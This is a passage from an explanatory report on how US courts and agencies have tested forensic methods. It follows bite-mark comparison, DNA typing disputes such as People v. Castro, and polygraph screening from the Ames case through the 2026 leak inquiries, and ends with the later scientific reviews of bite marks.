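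The scoring could also make poor results look much better. An examiner who chose the wrong person and missed the right one still got credit for excluding the other five, so the worst possible score was about 71%. A reported accuracy of 85% would therefore have been about halfway between the worst possible score and a perfect one.

There are reasons to doubt the 63.5% figure. It counts an examiner who called someone only a "possible" biter, and fewer than half of those who asked for the test finished it. The board also objected that the exercise had never been a proficiency test. In a 2001 study by Iain Pretty and David Sweet, ten board-certified dentists examined very clear bites in pigskin and had a lower false-positive rate, about 16%. But they had only two suspects to consider for each bite, and dentists with no bite-mark experience did about as well.

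Few judges examined whether bite-mark analysis was reliable. The Minnesota Supreme Court, still using its own version of *Frye*, held in 1994 that bite-mark analysis was no longer novel and so needed no hearing. In 2002 Indiana's highest court noted that it had seen no reason to reject the method in 1977 and that nobody had shown it had become less reliable since. A Louisiana court thought *Daubert* did not readily apply to experts who relied on observation instead of complex testing. In 2000 the Wyoming Supreme Court heard another burglary case involving a bite mark in a block of cheese. It cited *Daubert* and then listed courts that had admitted such evidence. It overturned the conviction only because the prosecutors had failed to hand over the orthodontist's report and CV.

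Some defence lawyers were partly to blame, because they raised procedural objections and never mentioned the error rates. But the party offering the evidence is supposed to show that it is sound, and the Indiana judges in effect shifted that burden to the defendant.

In an unpublished 2001 decision, Oklahoma's criminal appeals court barred dentists from naming the biter, which appears to be the first binding restriction on the method. Morgan (2024) writes in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* that no American court has ruled bite marks inadmissible, but this is true only of a complete ban, since Oklahoma still let a dentist call a wound a probable bite. In 2005 a federal judge in Michigan granted relief to a woman named Ege, who was serving life for murder. A dentist named Warnick had told her jury that of 3.5 million people in the Detroit area,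 only she could have left the mark. The judge faulted Warnick's record and his use of a number, but not the method itself. Yet a dentist who says that everyone's teeth are unique and that the defendant's match the mark is making a larger claim than Warnick did, because it rules out everyone else in the world and not just in the Detroit area.

### DNA typing reaches the courts

DNA typing came from university genetics. In 1986 Richard Buckland, a 17-year-old, confessed to killing a girl near Leicester, England. Police asked Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the city's university, to link him to the earlier murder of another girl. Jeffreys found that one man had raped both girls, and that the man was not Buckland. Police later identified the killer, Colin Pitchfork, who had persuaded a workmate to give blood in his name.

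The technique relies on stretches of DNA whose length varies from person to person. An enzyme cuts the DNA into fragments, and an electric current draws them through a gel, which sorts them by length. A radioactive probe attaches to the fragments that contain the variable stretches and leaves dark bands on an X-ray film. Most people show two bands for each probe, one from each parent. If the bands from two samples lie in clearly different places, the samples came from different people.

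If the bands line up, the laboratory estimates how many other people would also match. Suppose that each of a person's two bands accounts for 10% of the copies in the population. The share of people with both is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2%. With four probes and equally common bands, the laboratory multiplies the four 2% figures together and gets about one person in six million. The multiplication is valid only if the bands occur independently. If some communities share particular combinations, a chance match within such a community is more likely than calculated. Rawson made the same assumption of independence about teeth, but geneticists had the means to check it for DNA.

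Two American companies, Lifecodes and Cellmark, began selling DNA typing in 1987, and the FBI began its own testing in 1988. Thompson reports that observers saw the companies as racing to get their tests into court, because the first to win judges' acceptance could hope to license its test to crime laboratories. Early reports put the odds of a chance match at around one in thirty billion. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Genetic Witness* (1990) counted at least 185 cases in 38 states in which courts had admitted DNA evidence by January 1990. At first, almost nobody opposed the evidence. No state had general licensing rules for the laboratories that did the testing.

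The science behind DNA typing was sound, but forensic work is harder than medical testing. A hospital that gets an unclear result can draw more blood, whereas a crime laboratory may have only one small stain and be unable to repeat the test. The stain may also be decayed and full of bacteria, whose DNA can add bands of its own.

### *People v. Castro*

In February 1987, Vilma Ponce, who was seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter were stabbed to death in the Bronx. Detectives found a small bloodstain on the watch of Joseph Castro, who said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a DNA testing company, reported that it matched Ponce's. King writes in *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge To Credibility* that the company put the odds at 100 million to one.

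Castro's lawyers were Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld. Scheck told the Academy of Achievement that he was suspicious because Lifecodes had published no peer-reviewed articles and had not done some of the basic validation research. In late 1988 both lawyers attended a meeting on forensic DNA at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. According to the Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017), they discussed the evidence there with several scientists, including the geneticist Eric Lander and Richard Roberts, who testified for the prosecution.

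The hearing lasted twelve weeks. Partway through, expert witnesses met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement that the analysis had serious flaws. Two of the prosecution's scientists went back to the stand for the defence. Gerald Sheindlin, in *People v. Castro*, the judge's 1989 ruling, set out what had gone wrong:

- With one probe, Ponce's sample showed three bands and the watch showed five. Lifecodes put the two extra bands down to bacteria, but its own tests for bacterial DNA did not support that.
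- It tested the sex of the blood's source without running known male and female samples alongside.
- It carried on using a probe after finding that the probe was contaminated.
- It used one rule to declare a match and a different one to calculate how rare the match was.

Sheindlin accepted that DNA typing passed the *Frye* test. He then asked whether the laboratory, Lifecodes, had done this test properly, a step *Frye* does not require. He barred the claimed match but would have let the jury hear that the blood was not Castro's own, a simpler conclusion that nobody disputed. Castro pleaded guilty later in 1989, so Lifecodes was probably right about whose blood it was, but the court could not have known that from a sloppy test alone.

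The ruling also listed what a laboratory should disclose before trial, including its films, its notebooks and a written statement of its matching rule. Defence experts could now check the work in other cases.

### How the dispute ended

Lander took the argument to *Nature* in June 1989, writing, as quoted by BioWorld, that a laboratory had to meet higher standards to diagnose strep throat than to put a defendant on death row. The companies disagreed. Michael Baird of Lifecodes, who had testified in more than 50 cases, told the Christian Science Monitor (1991) that acceptance in the courts had been very good. Courts had also readily accepted bite-mark evidence.

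By 1993 Thompson could list about twenty courts that had refused DNA evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that the method was valid and reliable in skilled hands, and that standards were urgently needed. In April 1992, after two years of work, the National Research Council endorsed the principle of DNA typing and called for better laboratory practice. It proposed deliberately cautious frequency figures, which would favour defendants, to deal with the independence problem. Prosecutors called its advice unworkable, some geneticists called its statistics wrong, and the panel faced complaints of bias and improper influence.

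The DNA Identification Act of 1994 authorised a national DNA database run by the FBI and set up an advisory board to write quality standards. Laboratories that wanted federal grants or access to the database had to meet those standards, and their analysts had to take regular outside proficiency tests. That October Lander and Bruce Budowle, an FBI scientist who had been Lander's opponent, jointly wrote in *Nature* that the dispute "has been laid to rest". A second National Research Council report in 1996 replaced the cautious figures with a correction for related populations. It also advised laboratories to keep part of each sample when possible so that someone else could repeat the test. The FBI's binding standards took effect in 1998.

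### Why bite marks did not go the same way

Experts disputed both DNA typing and bite marks. Dentists often contradicted one another in court, and in *Milone* more of them opposed the evidence than supported it. But in the dispute over DNA typing, Lander could name the control that Lifecodes had left out, and the prosecution's own scientists agreed with him because they ran the same controls in their laboratories every day. A dentist who doubted a match could usually offer only a second opinion, which judges left to the jury to weigh.

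That shared knowledge came from a science that was also practiced outside policing. Geneticists used these methods to study inheritance and disease, and their careers did not depend on whether courts accepted the methods. Dentistry is also practiced outside policing, but dentists can treat patients without knowing how skin records a bite. The American Dental Association had no interest in making forensic dentistry a specialty.

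The third difference, probably the most important, is that scientists could test DNA typing and then repair it. Another scientist could reread the film, and a count of bands in the population could show whether the odds were right. When testing found a fault, a control could normally fix it. But better controls would not make skin record teeth more accurately. Bite-mark examiners had more to lose from honest testing, because it would probably have shown that they should stop naming biters at all.

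The grants and the database also gave laboratories a reason to accept standards, and nobody offered dentists anything similar. The critics were lucky too, because most defendants in 1987 could not have paid for a challenge like Castro's. By the time the critics succeeded, DNA evidence had been used in hundreds of convictions, and some lawyers wanted those cases reopened.

### DNA results overturn bite-mark convictions

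Scheck and Neufeld later founded the Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to free wrongly convicted people. Many bite-mark cases involved sexual assault or saliva, so there was often biological evidence to test.

Ray Krone was one of the first to benefit. An Arizona jury convicted him of murder in 1992, largely because two dentists matched his teeth to bites on the victim. One of them was Rawson, who had argued in a 1984 study that teeth are unique. Krone spent 32 months on death row before the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, because prosecutors had not disclosed a videotape of the match. A second jury convicted him in 1996. One juror recalled that the casts and the wound were "a perfect match". In 2002 DNA from blood and saliva at the scene pointed to Kenneth Phillips, who lived about 600 yards away and was already in prison for a sex crime. The other dentist now says that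 Phillips's teeth fit the bites better than Krone's do.

Other cases followed the same pattern. In Michigan, Warnick called Otero the only person in the world who could have left the bites, and Otero spent five months in jail before a DNA test cleared him. In Illinois, prosecutors dropped charges against Young after twelve years. In Massachusetts, DNA cleared Edmund Burke of a murder in which Levine had matched his teeth to a bite, but Levine still stood by the match. These cases show that certified and experienced dentists made confident matches that were wrong. They do not provide an error rate, because they include only arrests and convictions where DNA was available and somebody reopened the case.

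Two of the worst wrongful convictions based on bite marks were in Mississippi. Michael West, a dentist whom three professional bodies had disciplined, would describe his conclusions to juries as "indeed and without doubt". He matched Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer to marks on two small girls murdered about 18 months apart. Brooks was sentenced to life in prison and Brewer to death. In 1999 the Mississippi Supreme Court ruled in Brooks's appeal that bite-mark identification was admissible in the state. DNA tests excluded Brewer in 2001, but the district attorney thought the bite marks were enough to try him again, and Brewer stayed in custody for years more. Investigators eventually matched the DNA to Justin Albert Johnson, who confessed to both murders, and Brooks and Brewer were cleared in early 2008.

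## Polygraph screening of government staff since 1994

No test can check polygraph screening the way DNA could check bite-mark matches, because nobody can show that an employee has never betrayed a secret. Screening mistakes mostly come to light when investigators catch a spy in some other way. In February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been selling the names of the agency's Soviet informants to Moscow since 1985. Ames had passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

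The CIA kept using the polygraph after Aldrich Ames's arrest, although the government was arguing in court that polygraph results were unreliable. In 1992 Edward Scheffer, an airman who was helping Air Force investigators with drug cases, took a polygraph at their request. The examiner judged him truthful when he denied having used drugs since joining the service. A urine sample he had given shortly before the polygraph later tested positive for methamphetamine. Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result in his defence, but a 1991 military rule barred all polygraph evidence, and the court-martial convicted him.

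In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998) the Supreme Court upheld the rule by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the government relied on the same test for vital security decisions. Like *Frye*, the ruling applied only to evidence at trial, and agencies continued to screen staff.

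### Congress orders tests at the nuclear laboratories

In 1998 intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen secrets from the Energy Department laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at one of them, Los Alamos in New Mexico. That December an examiner working for the department gave Lee a polygraph test and judged him truthful, but FBI specialists who reviewed the charts disagreed. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, though not with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count.

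The Department of Energy had long used polygraphs in investigations but had never screened staff with them. That changed in March 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service, when the department began testing about 800 people in high-risk programmes. In August it proposed raising the number to 3,000. That autumn Congress passed a law that extended testing to 13,000 people and made the programme compulsory. After protests from laboratory staff, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced in December that testing 800 would be enough and that he hoped to change the law. Congress responded in 2000 by adding staff with access to another category of secret intelligence to the programme.

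Congress had protected private employees from the polygraph in 1988, but it was now pressing agencies to screen their staff with it. It had no new evidence that screening worked. The Office of Technology Assessment had found almost no such evidence in 1983, and Congress had closed that office in 1995.

### The National Academies study

The Energy Department commissioned a review from the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. In 2001, before the review was finished, Congress told the department to design a new polygraph programme that took the findings into account. The council released its conclusions in October 2002, and they appeared as a book, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

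The committee found 57 studies good enough to use for estimating polygraph accuracy. All concerned specific incidents, usually staged crimes, though four imitated screening by adding general questions at the end. Only one field study, a flawed one, dealt directly with screening job applicants. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that federal science agencies normally require for funding. The committee also thought the published results almost certainly overstated accuracy, because laboratory studies leave out much of the variation in real cases and examiners in many field studies knew the evidence against the suspect.

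The committee reached much the same conclusion as the 1983 review about tests on specific incidents. Among people with no training in beating the test, the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee expected screening to be less accurate, partly because the questions are vaguer. A clerk asked whether he took a file home yesterday knows the answer, but an engineer asked whether he ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know whether a remark to his wife counts. No agency the committee looked at had clear, stable criteria for judging the answers. A trained spy might also learn to beat the test by controlling his breathing or his thoughts, since a person can deliberately alter every response the machine records.

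The committee worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought the polygraph could reach in the field. The index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test, and can be read as the chance that the test will rank a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. An examiner has to choose how suspicious a chart must look before it counts as a failure, so the committee calculated results for two thresholds. The positive predictive value in the last row is calculated from the committee's figures.

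| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% (8 of 1,606) | 4.9% (2 of 41) |

At the first threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. At the second, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but 95% of those who fail are still innocent and eight of the ten spies pass. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might happen among criminal suspects, 83% to 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty. The test performs poorly in employee screening mainly because spies are so rare, and better machines or examiners could do little to fix this.

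Passing the test is also weak evidence of innocence. A pass at the second threshold lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council committee met officials in several agencies, including the FBI, and got the impression that many of them considered anyone who passed to be cleared.

Agencies do not publish their thresholds, but their failure rates suggest that most were lenient. The Defense Department reported that 290 of the 8,784 people it had tested, about 3%, either reacted significantly or gave substantive information. At the committee's first threshold, 16% would have failed. After catching Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for Moscow for years without ever having to take a polygraph, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and fewer than 1% had unresolved results. At the second threshold in the table,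 a spy who took three tests would have about an even chance of passing them all. His chances would be better if whatever got him through the first test also worked on the others.

Strict thresholds also cause harm. A commission led by former FBI director William Webster reported that the CIA had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers effectively suspended, some for years.

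The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. A doctor can follow a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, but no such test exists for disloyalty. The committee wrote that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should do no more than start an investigation.

### The Energy Department gives way

At first, in April 2003, the department chose to keep the programme. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham said the department already used a failed test only to trigger further investigation, as the study had advised. At least on paper, that addressed the problem of loyal staff who failed, but it did nothing about spies who passed. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico said overconfidence in the test could be the real danger to national security. Pete Domenici, the state's other senator, had written the 2001 provision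 that tied the programme to the study, and he asked the department to reconsider.

In September the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told a Senate committee that he had recommended cutting compulsory screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500. The final rule, issued three years later in October 2006, ended the screening of applicants and staff without a specific cause and required the department to record every test on audio and video. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the department would likely give fewer than 2,300 tests a year.

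"Specific cause" is a generous description, since one of the five causes was random selection by the department for a counterintelligence review, and two others covered people whom another agency wanted tested. Still, this was a large retreat from what Congress had ordered, and Congress had made it possible by requesting the study and then pressing the department to act on it.

The scientists were also unusually well placed to resist. A panel of intelligence experts that visited the laboratories for a House committee reported in 2000 that no government organisation had ever threatened the clearances of so many existing staff by introducing a polygraph. Applicants to the CIA and the NSA take the test before they are hired, and those who object can look for work elsewhere. The laboratories' physicists already had their jobs and were hard to replace, and the polygraph looked crude next to the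 measurements they worked with. They also had the support of two senators, one of whom chaired the committee that oversaw the department.

### Why other agencies kept the test

The study's arithmetic applied to every agency looking for spies, and 11 federal agencies were screening employees at the time. But Congress had told only the Energy Department to act on the study. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024) reports that 30 federal agencies now use the polygraph, though that figure includes investigations as well as screening.

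The agencies mainly defended polygraph screening as they had in the 1980s, by arguing that people tell examiners things they would not otherwise reveal and that the prospect of a test deters wrongdoing. The Energy Department had also argued that testing would give early warning of leaks and speed up temporary clearances. The National Research Council partly agreed. It thought screening probably did deter some violations, discourage some bad applicants and produce some admissions, because people believed the machine worked.

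The evidence for this deterrent effect comes from field reports and indirect research. The committee was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" about what makes deterrence work. The Defense Department's 290 cases don't settle the question, because the figure combines people who disclosed something with people whose charts merely looked suspicious. Ames had worked for more than 20 years at an agency that used polygraphs when he began to spy, so the prospect of another test evidently did not deter him. Nobody can count the officers that testing may have deterred, so an argument that rests on them is very hard to disprove.

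McSlarrow sensibly concluded from the study that random tests probably deter people better than tests they expect. That might justify testing a few people occasionally, but it would not justify rejecting anyone for a failed polygraph.

Some agencies also relied on research that outsiders could not check. The CIA had cited classified studies to the Office of Technology Assessment but would not share them. Supporters outside government, such as the American Polygraph Association, cited 80 projects with accuracy between 80% and 98%, but conceded that most concerned specific events. Agencies probably also keep the test because an official who abolishes it will be blamed for the next spy, while the applicants it wrongly rejects are scattered and can rarely prove the mistake.

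### Border guards and the shortage of recruits

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, grew rapidly in the 2000s, and so did misconduct. In the Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010, Congress noted that 129 CBP officials had been arrested on corruption charges since 2003. CBP's policy was already to polygraph every applicant for a law enforcement job, but in 2009 it tested fewer than 15% of them. The act required CBP to test them all.

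The committee's calculations are more favourable to this programme than to a search for spies, because drug use, theft and ties to smugglers are far more common among job applicants than espionage is among nuclear physicists. The agency also loses less from a false positive when it has not yet trained the person, though the error still harms the applicant.

About two-thirds of CBP applicants failed, according to a 2017 Associated Press report cited by Fox News, while the FBI and the Secret Service failed applicants at about half that rate. If CBP's test caught 80% of liars and wrongly failed 16% of honest people, as in the first column of the table, about 79% of applicants would have to be lying about something that mattered for two-thirds to fail. CBP may have attracted worse applicants than the FBI did. More likely, its examiners failed honest people at a much higher rate than 16%, or many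 of the "failures" were people who had admitted to something disqualifying.

*CBP Administered Polygraphs to Applicants Already Admitting Drug Smuggling, Human Trafficking* (Government Executive, 2017) describes an audit in which the Homeland Security inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was testing people who had already admitted to serious crimes. The auditors asked CBP to cancel a test once its staff had ruled the candidate unsuitable. These cases support the claim that applicants confess, but the polygraph charts added nothing to the confessions. In an earlier review, GAO had recommended that CBP record which sources of information showed applicants to be unsuitable. Those data are needed to compare the polygraph with a background check.

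By 2017 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could not fill about 1,800 Border Patrol jobs and 1,000 customs jobs, and President Trump wanted more border guards. A Senate report, summarised in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, blamed the polygraph rule for hampering recruitment and said forced overtime was driving officers to leave. In December 2016 Congress had already let CBP waive the test for veterans with a current top-secret clearance and a recent background investigation.

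In June 2017 the House voted 282 to 137 to go further, passing a bill that would have let CBP exempt some state and local police officers who had already passed a polygraph, some federal officers and many veterans. Writing for an immigrants' rights group, Breisblatt (2017) objected in *Congress Lowers Hiring Standards for Corruption and Abuse Plagued Border Patrol* that the bill would weaken hiring at an agency with a record of corruption and excessive force. Immigrant advocates defended the polygraph because they trusted the agency's other checks even less.

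The bill never became law. House members tried again in 2019, 2023 and 2024, and Senator Ruben Gallego introduced a similar bill in June 2025, complaining of "red tape and delays". PolicySoup's *S. 2163 (119th) Bill Overview* lists Gallego's bill as still in committee.

CBP's need for recruits did more than two scientific reviews had to persuade politicians to loosen the legal requirement for polygraphs. But they asked how many applicants the agency was losing to the test rather than how often it was wrong. Exempting people with long clean records does make sense on accuracy grounds, because that group presumably includes fewer liars, so a larger share of those who fail are innocent. Ordinary applicants still had to take the test.

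The agency also made the test easier to pass. GAO reports that CBP relaxed its rules on past marijuana use, among other changes, and that pass rates then generally improved. FEDmanager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes* reports a rise from 25% to 40%. If changing the marijuana rule can raise the pass rate, some of the earlier failures probably had little to do with corruption. The share of Border Patrol applicants who eventually started work rose from 1.1% to 1.8%, but that reflects changes to the whole hiring process.

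### Leak hunts in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the most visible use of the polygraph has been against leaks to the press. FBI director Kash Patel ordered tests for over two dozen current and former members of his security detail and for some other bureau staff. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, directed widespread testing in her department, and the acting head of the federal disaster agency reportedly had to take a polygraph. McHardy (2026) describes both cases in *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

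The largest known case came in the summer of 2026, after journalists reported that the war with Iran had left the United States short of munitions. Investigators tested about 50 of the 1,500 to 2,000 people on the Joint Staff, the military's planning body. Testing on this scale in a leak inquiry was rare and perhaps unprecedented. The Pentagon said it takes all leaks of classified information extremely seriously (The New Indian Express, *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data*, 2026).

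The polygraph is better suited to a leak inquiry than to routine screening, because a leak inquiry concerns a known event and a limited group of suspects. According to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026), very few people had access to the munitions figures. Two of its sources said nobody had failed the questions about leaking.

That result is only weak evidence that the leaker was not among the 50. At the first threshold in the National Research Council's table, about eight innocent people would have failed, and the chance of nobody failing would have been close to zero. The examiners were therefore probably using something nearer the second threshold. There, the chance that all 50 would pass is about two in three if one of them was the leaker, and about four in five if none was.

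O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, called the tests more theatre than fact in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. Such a test may still be enough for an investigator who wants a confession. In November 2026 Jordan Fox, chief of staff to the attorney general, told a meeting of the Justice Department's political appointees that one of them was leaking. Fox gave them 48 hours to own up, after which they could face a polygraph.

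## Scientific reviews of bite-mark analysis since 2009

The DNA results that cleared Brooks and Brewer in 2008 proved that one Mississippi dentist had been wrong twice, but did not show whether bite-mark analysis itself was at fault. In February 2009 the National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review of the field that Congress had requested. The committee concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any method except DNA analysis could consistently trace evidence to one particular person or object.

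The committee accepted that most forensic dentists believed they could identify a biter from a bite mark, but it found no scientific studies to support that belief and no large survey of how much people's teeth differ. It was the first authoritative body to make an adverse finding on the method, 34 years after *Marx*. The committee still thought research might show when a bite mark could be useful evidence.

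The report's main proposal was a federal agency, independent of police and prosecutors, that would fund research and set standards. Congress never created it. Judges did not have to follow the report, and most American criminal trials take place in state courts, which federal advisers do not supervise.

### Thirty-nine examiners and a hundred photographs

The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies bite-mark examiners, had meanwhile drawn up a decision tree for its members. Examiners first decide whether an injury is a bite, then whether they can make out the dental arches and individual tooth marks, and only then compare it with anyone's teeth. The board wanted to show that the tree worked, so Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty, both dentists, organised a test of its first two stages. They reasoned that the later stages were worthless if examiners could not do these reliably.

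Freeman and Pretty (2015), in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, describe the design. They put photographs of 100 injuries online, some of them suspected bites and some other patterned wounds, and told the examiners nothing about the cases. Of the 103 certified examiners they contacted, 39 judged all 100. For each injury there were up to three questions:

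1. Do the photographs contain enough to give an opinion on whether this is a human bite?
2. Is it a human bite, suggestive of one, or not one?
3. If it is a bite, does it show distinct arches and individual tooth marks?

All 39 examiners gave the same answer to the first question for only four of the 100 injuries. At least 90% of them still agreed with one another on 16 injuries after the second question, and on eight after the third.

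The study measured agreement among examiners rather than accuracy, because nobody knew for certain what had caused each injury. Still, when half the examiners call a wound a bite and the other half say it is not, about half must be wrong. The study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, most of the people invited did not finish it, and nobody had repeated it rigorously by 2018. An examiner in a real case might also ask for better photographs. But the participants were certified examiners following their own board's procedure, and they disagreed before reaching the harder task of identifying a suspect.

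### Steven Chaney and the Texas commission

In 1987 a Dallas jury convicted Steven Chaney of murder after John Sweek and his wife Sally were killed in their home. Nine witnesses had given Chaney an alibi. Two forensic dentists said his teeth matched a mark on John Sweek's left forearm, and one of them said there was a one-in-a-million chance that somebody else had made it. Chaney received a life sentence.

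A change in scientific opinion was usually not enough for a prisoner like Chaney to reopen his case, because appeal courts look mainly for legal errors at the trial. In 2013 Texas passed a law that let a court overturn a conviction if scientific evidence now available contradicted what the prosecution had relied on, and the jury would probably not have convicted had it heard that evidence. In 2015 the legislature made clear that the law also covered cases where an expert's own understanding had changed. ABA Journal's *Judges frees man imprisoned for 28 years; discredited bite-mark evidence is cited* reports that one of the dentists in Chaney's case had by then signed an affidavit calling his own testimony "scientifically unsound". Dallas prosecutors joined the request to overturn the conviction, and a judge freed Chaney in October 2015.

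The Innocence Project had also taken his case to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a permanent state body that the legislature created in 2005 to investigate complaints about forensic work, and asked it to examine bite-mark comparison itself. A four-member panel held a hearing in Fort Worth that November. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Lives in Balance, Texas Leads Scrutiny of Bite-Mark Forensics* describes Chaney fighting back tears as he watched forensic dentists argue over the method. The panel's chair, Henry Kessler, later told Houston Press that practically everyone agreed there was no scientific basis for attaching a probability to a bite mark.

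In February 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons. It also ordered a review of past cases, which the dentists' board promised to help find, according to the Innocence Project's *In a Landmark Decision, Texas Forensic Science Commission Issues Moratorium*. A panel member said the commission had identified 35 cases, according to *Attorneys Say U.S. Sailor was wrongfully Convicted Based on Bite Mark Evidence* (2016).

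Like the National Research Council, the Texas commission could not order judges to do anything. But Chaney's lawyers could start an investigation by filing a complaint, whereas a prisoner cannot start a review by a national panel. The commission then had a particular conviction to examine, and it could ask the dentists who defended the method to present their evidence in public. It also continued to exist after reaching a conclusion, unlike the 2009 committee, and had staff lawyers who could look for old trial transcripts. Any defendants they found could then use the 2013 law. That law probably mattered as much as the commission did, since Chaney left prison four months before the commission made its recommendation.

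The state's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent in December 2018. Judge Barbara Parker Hervey's 68-page opinion also reviewed the rest of the prosecution's case. The Texas Tribune's *Texas court throws out 1987 murder conviction* (2018) quotes her finding that each piece was questionable or had since been discredited.

### The Justice Department in 2016 and 2017

Seven months after the Texas recommendation, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several methods that examiners use to match evidence to a source. Its co-chair Eric Lander was the geneticist who had challenged DNA typing in *Castro*. PCAST set a stricter test than the 2009 committee had. It considered a method valid only if studies had shown that different examiners could repeat it and get the same results, and had measured how often examiners were wrong on samples from known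 sources. This is close to validation as this report uses the term, except that PCAST dealt separately with whether a given examiner had applied the method properly.

PCAST found bite-mark analysis far from meeting this standard. The few relevant studies had high false positive rates, and examiners could not consistently agree even on whether a mark was a bite. PCAST also thought the method was unlikely ever to become valid, and advised the government against spending much money on trying to validate it. The 2009 report, by contrast, had called for more research.

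Attorney General Loretta Lynch rejected PCAST's advice on what courts should admit, saying that the existing legal standards rested on sound science and sound legal reasoning. PCAST had also criticised methods that federal prosecutors relied on far more, such as matching bullets to guns, and accepting its standard for bite marks would have made it awkward to reject that standard for bullets. In 2021 the Justice Department published a longer reply, which disputed PCAST's view that only one kind of study could establish an error rate. That argument has merit for firearms, where examiners have done many studies of other kinds, but little for bite marks, where the other kinds of study had also produced poor results.

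Lynch did accept some outside advice from the National Commission on Forensic Science, which her department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, had set up in 2013. Its members included scientists, judges, defence lawyers and prosecutors. In September 2016, on the commission's recommendation, she told the department's examiners to stop claiming "reasonable scientific certainty". The dentists' strongest conclusion had used nearly the same words. The commission needed the attorney general to renew its charter, and in April 2017 Lynch's successor, Jeff Sessions, let it lapse. He gave the work to an adviser and a task force inside the department, which put a major user of the methods in charge of examining them, as had happened with the Pentagon's polygraph research in the 1960s.

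### The NIST review and the dentists' reply

Congress had funded NIST to review the foundations of forensic methods one at a time. For bite marks, the NIST team read more than 400 sources and drew on a 2019 meeting of almost 50 practitioners, researchers and other interested people. In *Bitemark Analysis*, a draft for public comment, Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) concluded that the data did not support any of the three premises the method depends on: that front teeth are unique, that skin records them accurately, and that examiners can read the result.

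On the first, they found that nobody had surveyed a population to learn how common particular features of the teeth's biting edges are. On the second, they reported that several bites by one person on one victim may not look alike. They also warned that experiments on cadavers probably make the method look better than it is, because the researcher controls the angle and force of the bite and the body does not struggle. The examiners' disagreements counted against the third.

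The draft also described a 1960 experiment by Fearnhead, a British dentist. He had several people bite into food and concluded that courts should never use tooth marks in flesh to identify anyone. The experiment came 15 years before *Marx* and also before Whittaker's test on pigskin.

NIST received nine public comments and made only minor changes before it published the final version in March 2023. It has no power to regulate forensic work, but it supports the national committees that write forensic standards. Their dental subcommittee soon stopped developing standards for recognising or comparing bite marks, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023).

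The dentists' board replied that year jointly with the American Society of Forensic Odontology and the dental section of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). In the AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, they agreed that nobody knows how accurately skin records teeth or how common particular features are, and that DNA had proved some past opinions wrong. They mainly objected that NIST had judged them by a practice they had given up years earlier. The board's guidelines no longer let dentists name the biter. Dentists may only exclude a person, not exclude him, or call the comparison inconclusive. The groups wrote that the known mistakes came from the 1980s and 1990s.

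They also argued that height and eye colour help to narrow down suspects even though they are not unique either, and that skin may distort a bite mark without making a child's look like an adult's. They objected that none of NIST's authors was a forensic dentist and that the Freeman and Pretty study was unpublished. They said the study may have exposed poor training more than a flaw in the method. They also asked why lawyers who want bite marks kept out of court still hire forensic dentists when doing so helps a defendant.

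Some of this is fair. Nobody knows how many old bite-mark opinions were right, and dentists must still record injuries on dead bodies and abused children, now without a national standard. But the comparison with height doesn't work. "Six feet tall" is useful because anyone can estimate how many men are that tall, and nobody has done the equivalent count for teeth. A jury that hears that a defendant is "not excluded" can't tell whether ten people in the city would also fit, or half of it.

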